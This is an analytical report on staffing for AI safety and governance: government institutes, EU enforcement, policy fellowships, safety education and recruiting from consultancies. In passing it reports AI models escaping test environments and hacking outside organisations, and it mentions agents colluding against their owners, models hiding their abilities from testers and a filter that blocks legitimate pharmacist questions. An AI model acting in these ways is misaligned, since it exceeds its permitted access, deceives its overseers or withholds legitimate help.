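Governments need many of the same scarce people as AI companies and charities. A government without AI specialists has to take companies' word for which tests they ran, what the results mean and whether a safety measure works. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) because it wanted this expertise at the centre of government, according to the institute's *Careers* page.

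In 2026, after news about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but companies did not have to grant such access until August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

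Specialists also help to write the rules. Officials might want extra duties to apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would then need to set a threshold that covers dangerous models without burdening harmless ones. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, made this point to Transformer for its 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. He thinks rule-writers need to understand how companies train and release models.

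A government that pays outside testers such as METR or Apollo instead still needs someone who can decide what to test and recognise a weak report. Outside testers also often depend on the companies for access. Hiring specialists doesn't make a government fully independent either, because many of them, like Irving, come from the companies. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to AISI and then advised the prime minister, and Simon Möller left Google for the EU's AI Office.

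### Staff and money in London and Washington

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with £100 million and had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its undated job advertisement, *Research Scientist*, offers £85,000 to £135,000. Technical employees' pay combines a base salary with a "technical talent allowance", and the institute contributes 28.97% of the base salary to their pensions.

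AISI also got permission to hire without the open competition that UK civil service jobs normally go through. The ministry argued that it had to build the team quickly and couldn't find the skills elsewhere in government. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* describes how the commission approved a whole class of jobs at once, for a small number of people, provided that candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews.

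In November 2026 the institute had no open technical research or engineering posts, though it was advertising for someone to run its workplace technology. It may have filled the team, spent the money or been between hiring rounds. Keeping senior people may be harder than finding junior ones, since the *Careers* page now lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, the research director, as former staff.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, its budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

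CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its research on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Critics fear that political staff could suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A committee of the House of Representatives has advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's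 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to close, but wouldn't by itself protect the staff from pressure.

### What the EU's new powers require

AISI had many specialists but, in 2025 at least, no law like the EU's to enforce. The EU has the opposite problem. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to investigate the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. It can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it, and order the company to reduce a risk. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office's director, quoted in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*,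 says it can restrict sales of the model in Europe in extreme cases.

Each power creates work for several kinds of staff. To evaluate a model's hacking ability, technology specialists have to design tests, run them and defend the results against a company that knows the model much better. An investigation also needs lawyers, paralegals to organize the case files, and operations staff to follow up on late replies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises for all four. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission can also interview company employees, so it needs people who know what to ask.

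Apart from investigations, the office watches for new risks, drafts guidelines and codes of practice, and checks that every provider has a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data. It also runs separate complaint channels for the public, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

Member states share enforcement with the AI Office, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the office supervises those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. According to Transformer, the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

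Two of the office's units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, handles risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, while the Commission told the European Parliament that its safety unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds.

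The Commission expects to add about 40 contract staff during 2027 if the budget allows. McNeil's figure of 38 extra people probably refers to the same posts. The table compares these numbers with what outsiders have asked for.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office, December 2024 | about 85 |
| Whole AI Office, autumn 2025 | over 125 |
| Whole AI Office, 2026 | over 140 |
| The two enforcement units, July 2026 | 71 |
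| The two units if the Commission fills all the 2027 posts and nobody leaves | about 111 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | 160 |
| Axel Voss's minimum for implementing the Act | over 200 |

*Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) gives the 2024 figure and the highest target. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the 200 in place by the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain's target appears in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both targets are judgements about what would be adequate, so the gap is not a measured shortage. The office's own plans are better evidence that it hires too slowly. In autumn 2025 it had over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In its 2026 reply to the European Parliament, the Commission reported only that the office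 had more than 140.

By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The two units have fewer than three people per signatory, and those people have many other duties. A panel of 60 independent experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency support the office, which lightens the load somewhat. The EU has postponed its rules on standalone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, but this doesn't reduce the work on general-purpose models.

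### The first investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during testing. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

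The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, but the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. Deciding these cases requires technical experts to work out how the models escaped and whether the developers should have foreseen it, and legal experts to determine what the exemption covers. If each case took a team of eight, a modest number invented for illustration, two cases would occupy more than a fifth of the 71 people.

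The slow start may have little to do with staffing, since the Commission got its powers only in August and a legal mistake in its first big case would be damaging. But if another model escaped next month, the same people would have to deal with that too.

### Why the EU hires slowly

The EU's AI Office advertised jobs in 2025 with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which makes these salaries more competitive, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. AISI pays more than the AI Office but less than the companies. The lowest salary in AISI's research scientist advertisement is about $115,000 at the exchange rate Transformer uses, close to the top of the AI Office's range before tax. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

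Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who campaigns for a larger office. The institute also gives money to Transformer's publisher. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it.

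The contracts also make recruitment harder. The 2027 posts in Brussels are for one year, renewable up to a total of six. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for a legal officer in the AI Office, specifies a nine-month probation for staff at this level. A senior engineer would therefore be leaving a permanent job for one with only about three months of security between the end of probation and the first renewal. Some people would accept this for the chance to investigate OpenAI, but someone with a mortgage might not.

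### What governance employers say they lack

Many technically strong candidates don't know how government works. Interviews by MATS Research, few of which were about governance, found that some couldn't say which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive, or how an idea becomes a regulation. In her review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek describes a similar need for people who understand government, but she is less sure about governance than about any other part of the field. The most thorough public survey she could find dates from 2023.

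Suppose a researcher finds that a standard test for dangerous biological knowledge misses an important risk. To get this fixed, she has to find out which agency relies on the test, whether it can replace the test without a new law, and who will object. Then she has to explain the problem in two pages to an official with no scientific training who has ten minutes to read them. If the agency agrees to fix only part of the problem, she has to decide whether to accept that and ask for the rest next year.

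Someone new to policy work can learn the names of the agencies from a book, but it is much harder to learn that way when a minister is ready to listen, whose informal approval matters, or how to work with someone who distrusts their organisation. People learn these things by watching colleagues and making mistakes, and much of what they learn from, such as a private meeting that went badly, never becomes public. For this reason, employers often expect candidates to have done a government internship.

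Employers also want people with both technical and policy skills. Zurek found signs of strong demand for them, mostly in unpublished data, along with demand for experienced political operators. Someone with both skills can notice that a legal definition doesn't match how engineers build a system without waiting for two specialists to confer, but few people have spent years on both.

The AI Office mostly tries to combine technical and legal skills in a team. Its technology specialists need expertise in areas such as model evaluation or security, while knowledge of EU policy is an advantage but not a requirement. Its legal officers need two or three years' experience with digital, competition or product safety law, and must know the legal problems that AI raises. The specialists and legal officers work on cases together. This looks more realistic than searching for people who can do everything,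 at least for an office with 71 people in its enforcement units, but a member of Congress with one adviser on technology can't divide the work that way.

### Who is allowed to apply

Many capable people can't take government jobs. The European Commission requires citizenship of an EU country, which excludes most British and American experts. It also requires thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory level in a second. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few AI experts, and that many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

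Balancing nationalities is a more disputed obstacle. Transformer reports pressure to represent all 27 member states, but András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts there is a formal rule. The legal officer advertisement encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but it reserves no posts for them and says that selection is on merit. Any effect must therefore come from informal preferences, which are hard to measure.

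AISI has more freedom in hiring, which probably explains some of its speed. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or permission to stay in the UK indefinitely. Some posts also require security vetting. The lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten, so a researcher who arrived last year could test models at AISI but would probably have to wait years to do the most secret work.

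Location further reduces the number of candidates. People who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and EU specialists usually have to live in Brussels. Technical researchers can often move between employers in London or Berkeley, or work remotely, but a policy specialist who moves from Brussels to Washington can no longer use much of what she knows about institutions, and may not be eligible for a government job there.

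### How policy fellowships work

Policy fellowships are meant to give newcomers experience they can't get by reading. Zurek found about 15 to 20 such fellowships for people concerned about extreme risks from AI. She guesses that several hundred people finish them each year, which would be roughly 30 per programme.

The Centre for Governance of AI (GovAI) and IAPS run research fellowships, in which each fellow does a project under an expert and gets to know people in the field. Fellows come from many professions. GovAI had 36 fellows in its British programme between January and April 2026, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), and 16 in its Washington programme between June and August, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

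Other programmes place people inside the institutions they want to influence. TechCongress puts people with technical backgrounds into congressional offices for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows for up to two years in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Talos arranges similar placements in Europe, mostly at think tanks. Outside donors usually pay, so a congressional office gets a specialist without using its own budget.

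The employers who spoke to MATS Research would probably prefer placements, since they thought working inside a congressional office, an agency or a think tank was far more useful than a policy project done in isolation. GovAI's fellows have supervisors and colleagues, but a fellow who writes an excellent paper on licensing may still never have seen an official reject a proposal. A research fellowship suits someone who wants to work out what the rules should be, but someone who wants to get them adopted would learn more from a year in a legislature.

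There is little public evidence about what fellows do after their programmes. Zurek cites Chris Clay's combined tally for several technical and governance programmes, in which about 80% of former participants stayed in the field. Both she and Clay doubt the number is reliable. Policy careers are also hard to classify. A former fellow who advises a transport ministry on self-driving cars may use what she learned without appearing in any count of AI safety jobs. Another may work on AI policy as a lobbyist for a company that opposes regulation.

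GovAI has at least published the names of its 52 fellows, so someone could look them all up in two years and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. That would give a rough idea of the programme's effect.

### Do donors buy influence?

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. They worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and some were involved in talks about how Congress should regulate AI. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also pointed to the funder's links with OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit from rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

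Horizon and its funder replied that the donor didn't choose the fellows or their placements, and that Horizon didn't tell fellows what to advise. Scientific societies have paid for similar placements since the 1970s, sending scientists to work in Congress because its members have few technical staff.

This reply addresses the fear that fellows take orders, but donors can influence policy without giving any. They can fund fellowships in AI rather than in housing, for example, and a programme that recruits through AI safety groups will attract people who already worry about extreme risks. An adviser who sincerely believes that AI could cause a catastrophe will bring up that risk more often than one who doesn't. If the adviser is right, Congress benefits from hearing about the risk, but it should also know who funds the fellowship.

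The critics also haven't shown that offices with Horizon fellows acted differently from similar offices without them. That would be difficult to show, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably more interested in AI already. Offices without fellows are also subject to outside influence, and may get their technical advice from company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the outcome.

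Horizon kept placing fellows after the article, and the field still gets most of its charitable money from the same funder. More donors would help, as would a public list of where each fellow works and who pays them. Congress could also pay the fellows itself. Twenty fellows at $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of what the government now gives CAISI. Critics might then reasonably ask who chose them.

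## The case for teaching safety to the whole AI workforce

People who will never join a safety team make many of the decisions that affect an AI system's safety. An engineer picks the training data, a product manager decides how many failed tests to accept before launch, and a hospital or bank decides what the system may do unsupervised. A few thousand specialists can't check all these decisions. One response is to make safety ordinary knowledge for everyone who builds or uses AI, as it is for people who build aircraft.

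### Safety as part of engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that AI safety continues what engineers have long done for aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on blurred images or mislabelled data. Others dealt with attacks on models, or with systems that nobody can monitor properly. Much of this work resembles control theory or reliability engineering, and people can do it without any opinion on superintelligence.

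They warn that presenting AI safety as mainly a defence against human extinction may exclude people who do safety work for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

The review probably exaggerates how much of the field is ordinary engineering. Its search terms included any word beginning with "robust", which was bound to bring in many papers about noise. It also stops at November 2023 and leaves out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much work on advanced AI first appears.

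Engineers have useful habits to teach. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes system safety engineering, which examines how the parts of a system interact, because accidents can happen even when no single part fails. For example, a hospital's model might correctly flag a dangerous prescription but send the alert after the doctor has signed the prescription and gone home.

Engineering covers only part of AI safety, though. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that defining the field as a branch of safety engineering leaves out projects that prevent harm by other methods. A treaty on military AI would be one example.

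### Who can judge a safeguard

The best argument for teaching safety broadly is that people who know what a system is for can judge which safeguards do more good than harm. Suppose a hospital gives its pharmacists a chatbot with a filter that blocks questions about lethal doses. The filter would make sense on a public website, but a pharmacist treating an overdose needs the answer quickly. If the filter blocks 2,000 legitimate questions a year and each takes an extra ten minutes to answer, the hospital loses about 330 hours of pharmacists' time, and some patients wait longer for treatment. A pharmacist who had learned some AI safety might suggest recording such questions and reviewing the unusual ones instead of blocking them all. She might also ask for a safeguard that outsiders wouldn't think of, such as a check that the patient's weight is in kilograms.

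*Math for AI Safety*, by the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining what it should do, choosing how to measure that, training it, testing it and deploying it. Machine learning researchers mostly work on training and testing, and engineers on deployment. The first two stages depend on other people. If a company wants a recommendation system to benefit users but measures only the time they spend on the site, content that leaves them angry or addicted can score well. More testing against the same measure won't reveal the mistake.

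The argument is weaker when the harm falls on strangers. A product manager knows what a delay costs her company, but has less reason to think about someone who might use the product to attack a power station. General-purpose models are also a difficult case, because nobody knows everything people will use them for.

Many users already make these judgements alone. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. Among those who used AI at work, 55% of the practitioners and 43% of the public did so without their employer's endorsement. Most respondents were European and were recruited through email lists, social media and a survey exchange, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But if unapproved use is close to this common, rules that cover only approved tools will miss much of what employees do with AI.

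The experts researchers consult about AI risk also include few people who build the most advanced systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

### What AI researchers think of the benefits and risks

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey. About 7.6% started it, and the final analysis included 4,260 responses (4.3% of those invited). The team published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). A later analysis, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), found that 87% of the respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed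 or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

AI researchers and the public differ more about benefits than about harms. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When choosing harms from a list, both groups put disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top.

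O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down what worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

That reads too much into a question about a single worry. Someone may think AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry most about fraud, because it is happening now. The team also used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. Some answers about malicious use may also refer to catastrophes.

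A better-known survey, of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts in 2023, gives a more alarming impression. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and that the survey treated researchers as if they could foresee the future. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The organisation ran the survey again in 2024, but the *FAQ* lists the results as still to come.

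The two surveys are compatible, because one covered how likely a disaster is and the other covered what worries people most. Both predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so researchers' views may have changed a lot.

Many researchers see both large benefits and large risks in AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41% saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In a smaller survey of 475 members of an AI association, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly.

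A course for such people doesn't need to start by persuading them that AI has risks. Two thirds of the researchers in the London survey even agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. But many of them may not know what to do about the risks.

### How much they know about safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Most were academics, and many had published at a leading machine learning conference. The table shows how many had never heard of each idea or had only heard its name. The first four ideas come from AI safety and the rest from machine learning.

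| Idea | What it means | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
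| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make its average error on the data as small as possible | 43% |

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well.

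People who knew these ideas tended to worry more. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not having read the research, but it could also be that worrying about AI leads people to read about it. The link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other.

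People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. More than 40% of these experts said they didn't know the term "empirical risk minimisation", although most of them have probably done it. And 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

The answers partly support Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's worry about resistance. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. A compulsory course that opened with human extinction might irritate nearly half the students. But only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time, so most would probably accept a course on safety methods. People already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, which would make the profession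 look more receptive than it is.

### Whether teaching changes minds

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants rated nine statements about AI, read a short text chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The four texts were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning about several technologies; and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts changed their views by a statistically significant amount.

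Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested less than five minutes of reading, and few people change a considered opinion that quickly.

Courses appear to improve knowledge more than they change attitudes. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluated one-day workshops, with 163 responses afterwards. Students reported knowing more about AI (a medium effect size of 0.45) and feeling more confident (0.28), but their opinions of AI hardly changed. The only statistically significant change in opinion, in worry about jobs, was tiny and could easily be chance given the number of questions. Effects on career interest were also small. Students rated their own knowledge, so part of the reported gain may reflect greater confidence.

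*The World of AI* (2025) reported a bigger improvement from a longer course for first-year engineers, whose average scores on responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5. The first score came from a survey before the course and the second from final presentations, which students had time to prepare. This makes the two hard to compare, and scores would probably have risen somewhat even if the students had learned little.

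The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Those who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree. The class may have convinced them, or students who already thought AI was important may have been keener to take it.

Broad teaching may not depend much on changing people's opinions, which is hard to do. An engineer can learn to test whether a model cheats in its evaluations without believing that AI might end civilisation. It matters more whether she still runs the test five years later with a deadline approaching, and her teachers can't learn that from a quiz or a presentation.

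### Courses and money at universities

A university can put safety into a compulsory course, offer it as an option, or pay doctoral students to work on it. Only a compulsory course reaches students who would never choose a safety option or sign up for a course like BlueDot's. The compulsory course could also use real cases of failure at each of Levine's five stages. For example, students might have to work out why a recommendation system that passes all its tests still harms its users.

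Doctoral funding, by contrast, trains a few people in depth. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments fund scholarships in neglected areas of AI reliability and security, and create routes for foreign specialists to work in the United States. In the longer term, they want more scholarships and research grants for undergraduate and graduate students in AI. They also suggest giving researchers cheaper access to advanced models, without which a funded student may have nothing useful to study.

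These proposals are the team's own. In the survey, 53 of the 515 invited experts rated research topics for importance and for how much progress $10 million would bring within two years. All but one of the 53 rated at least one topic as both important and tractable. Five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle to work on dangerous capabilities, such as testing whether a model could help make biological weapons. This is some support for spending on people, but it comes from very few experts.

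Assuming a five-year doctorate costs $500,000, including computing, $10 million would pay for 20 students. Those who started in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032, though their research could be useful before then.

### Open problems for mathematicians

In a September 2026 article, Levine tries to recruit mathematicians, who already have deep training in another subject, to AI safety. The article is arranged by mathematical field, so a logician or a probabilist can go straight to the relevant section. Each section ends with at least one open problem that requires no previous experience in AI safety. Levine wants mathematicians to choose problems partly because solving them would benefit society, an attitude he calls "civic".

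The first problem comes from logic. Two programs play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each can read the other's code before it moves. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if the axioms prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", they also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. The axioms can prove this, so they also prove that both FairBots cooperate.

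A real program can't search for proofs forever, so a practical FairBot checks only proofs up to some length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough. The open problem, MAIS-01, is to find how much longer the proof of the conclusion in Löb's theorem must be than the proof of its premise. A good answer would let researchers calculate how large k has to be. This matters for safety because AI agents that can read each other's code might cooperate for everyone's benefit, or collude against their owners in ways people can't detect.

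The second problem, MAIS-02, is to work out what an agent believes. A delivery drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map shows a motorway as the customer's garden. Suppose a medical agent chooses between two treatments. The first works only on patients with a hidden condition, and the second only on patients without it. Researchers vary the share of patients with the condition and see when the agent changes its choice. If it is indifferent when the share is 40%, then 0.4 times its estimated cure rate for the first treatment among patients with the condition equals 0.6 times its estimate for the second among patients without it, so it must believe the first rate is 1.5 times the second.

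Richens and Everitt extend this trick with a theorem showing that researchers can recover an approximate model of cause and effect from the behaviour of almost any agent that does well under many such changes. The theorem assumes that researchers know the agent's goal and can learn the exact probability of each action. In practice they see only individual actions, so Levine asks how many experiments they would need.

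It is unclear how much such theory would reduce risk soon. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated practical testing and monitoring well above theoretical work on machine learning. But the survey's two-year limit put slow research at a disadvantage, and a mathematician who wants to prove theorems may be of little use as a tester.

### Hiring consultants

AI safety could also borrow people who already have the technical skills. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in IT consultancies. Coefficient Giving, which might pay for such work, funded the study. The team screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered services related to machine learning. Of the roughly 3.3 million staff at these firms, the team estimated that 1,121 had the skills for machine learning research (80% interval: 252 to 3,165).

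To meet the strict definition, a person had to be able to build and train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why a model was misbehaving. Two people read 585 CVs and judged that 153 met it. The team then tried three keyword searches and three language models on the same CVs to see how often each was wrong. It combined the results from these six methods for the consultancies' staff with an assumption about how common such skills are, from 10% at the smallest firms to 0.1% at the largest.

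That assumption matters because the skills are rare. The combined method found 79% of the qualified people in the test set and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. In a firm where one employee in 1,000 qualifies, it would wrongly accept about 74 people for every qualified employee. The team corrects for this statistically, but a small mistake in the error rates or the assumed share can change the total a lot.

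The team also tried the method on well-known AI companies, with poor results. It found only 9 qualified people among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, and none among the 872 at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Schons and colleagues explain that the assumed shares suited consultancies, and that for Anthropic they had only keyword counts, without language-model ratings of individual CVs. But they did have such ratings for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where the estimates were only 96 and 237 out of 6,500 employees each. At OpenAI, each language model on its own had accepted between 397 and 845 people. Missing ratings therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the low assumed shares probably caused much of the error.

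This failure suggests that the method undercounts firms with many researchers. However, the 403 firms include Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop their own language models and account for about 72 of the 1,121 people. The total is best read as between a few hundred and a few thousand people, nearly all of whom already have jobs. Skill is also concentrated. About 80% of the total work at 81 firms, and 126 others show no sign of it.

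The practical test is more convincing. The team approached 97 companies, including 57 outside its list of consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a three-day trial in summer 2025. Each had to write code that makes a model forget chosen knowledge in stages, and fit it into an existing set of tests. Three firms scored over 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Most charged between $45 and $350 an hour, and two worked for free. AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30–40% on the same task, but much stronger models have come out since.

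The success rate of five out of eight shouldn't be applied to the whole industry, because the team had already rejected weaker applicants. The trial shows that some consultancies can carry out a difficult safety task within days when someone else has defined it. Even the good ones preferred to have an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, set the direction. If one such researcher could direct 15 consultants, which is a generous assumption, using all 1,121 consultants would require about 75 senior researchers, who are the hardest people for the field to hire.

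### Shallow teaching and hard problems

The main objection to broad teaching is that it is too shallow for the worst dangers, which need specialists. Nobody can learn in 20 hours how to supervise a system that is better than its supervisors at almost everything. Brief training may even do harm if it makes people overconfident. The Australian students became more confident after a single day. An engineer with a certificate might approve a system that she should have sent to an expert. Short training for civil servants carries the same risk.

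A course for everyone would also tend to teach what is easiest to test in an exam. If its content matched the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, students would learn a lot about noisy data and little about models that hide their abilities from testers, yet they might reasonably conclude that they had learned AI safety.

The reply is that specialists and everyone else have different jobs. Any engineer who designs a building should know when to have a specialist examine the ground, even if she can't do the analysis herself. In AI, a developer who understands why a monitor exists is less likely to switch it off to save money, and more likely to report a strange result. More colleagues like that might also make it easier for Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind to get its measures adopted.

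Some important safety work also falls within existing professions. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated several kinds of security engineering as highly important but hard to advance with $10 million. These included controlling who can use a model and protecting the software that goes into it. Only a handful of experts rated each kind. Companies already employ engineers who do this kind of work for other software, and a course could teach them what is different about AI.

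This reply doesn't justify teaching everyone the same amount. CSET estimates that 519,000 people develop AI systems in the United States. A 20-hour course for all of them would take about 5,800 person-years, several times what the whole safety field works in a year. The same course for the roughly 11,000 employees of the four leading companies in Olson's count would take about 120. Those companies build the models that specialists worry about most, so a course there would be the least time-consuming way to find out whether broad teaching changes what people build.

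## The case that recruiting can do harm

Recruiting could also leave the world worse off. Critics said that training programmes were speeding up AI, filling the field with newcomers who deferred to their mentors, and producing more researchers than the field could employ. Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to these concerns in 2023 in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, and called them real and important.

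### Whether recruiting speeds up AI

Some people who were early to take AI risk seriously later founded or joined the companies that now build the most advanced models. When a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, prominent people in AI safety urged engineers to apply and wealthy allies invested, according to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a forum post. The post criticizes 80,000 Hours for still recommending jobs there, although Anthropic has since turned to selling its models. *What just happened?* blames the safety community for helping all three leading companies race ahead "under the banner of safety".

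Critics also think safety research itself helps the companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. For example, if a safety team stops a model from ignoring instructions, a bank may be more willing to buy it, and the bank's money helps pay for the next model. Irving had a similar worry when he worked at AI companies.

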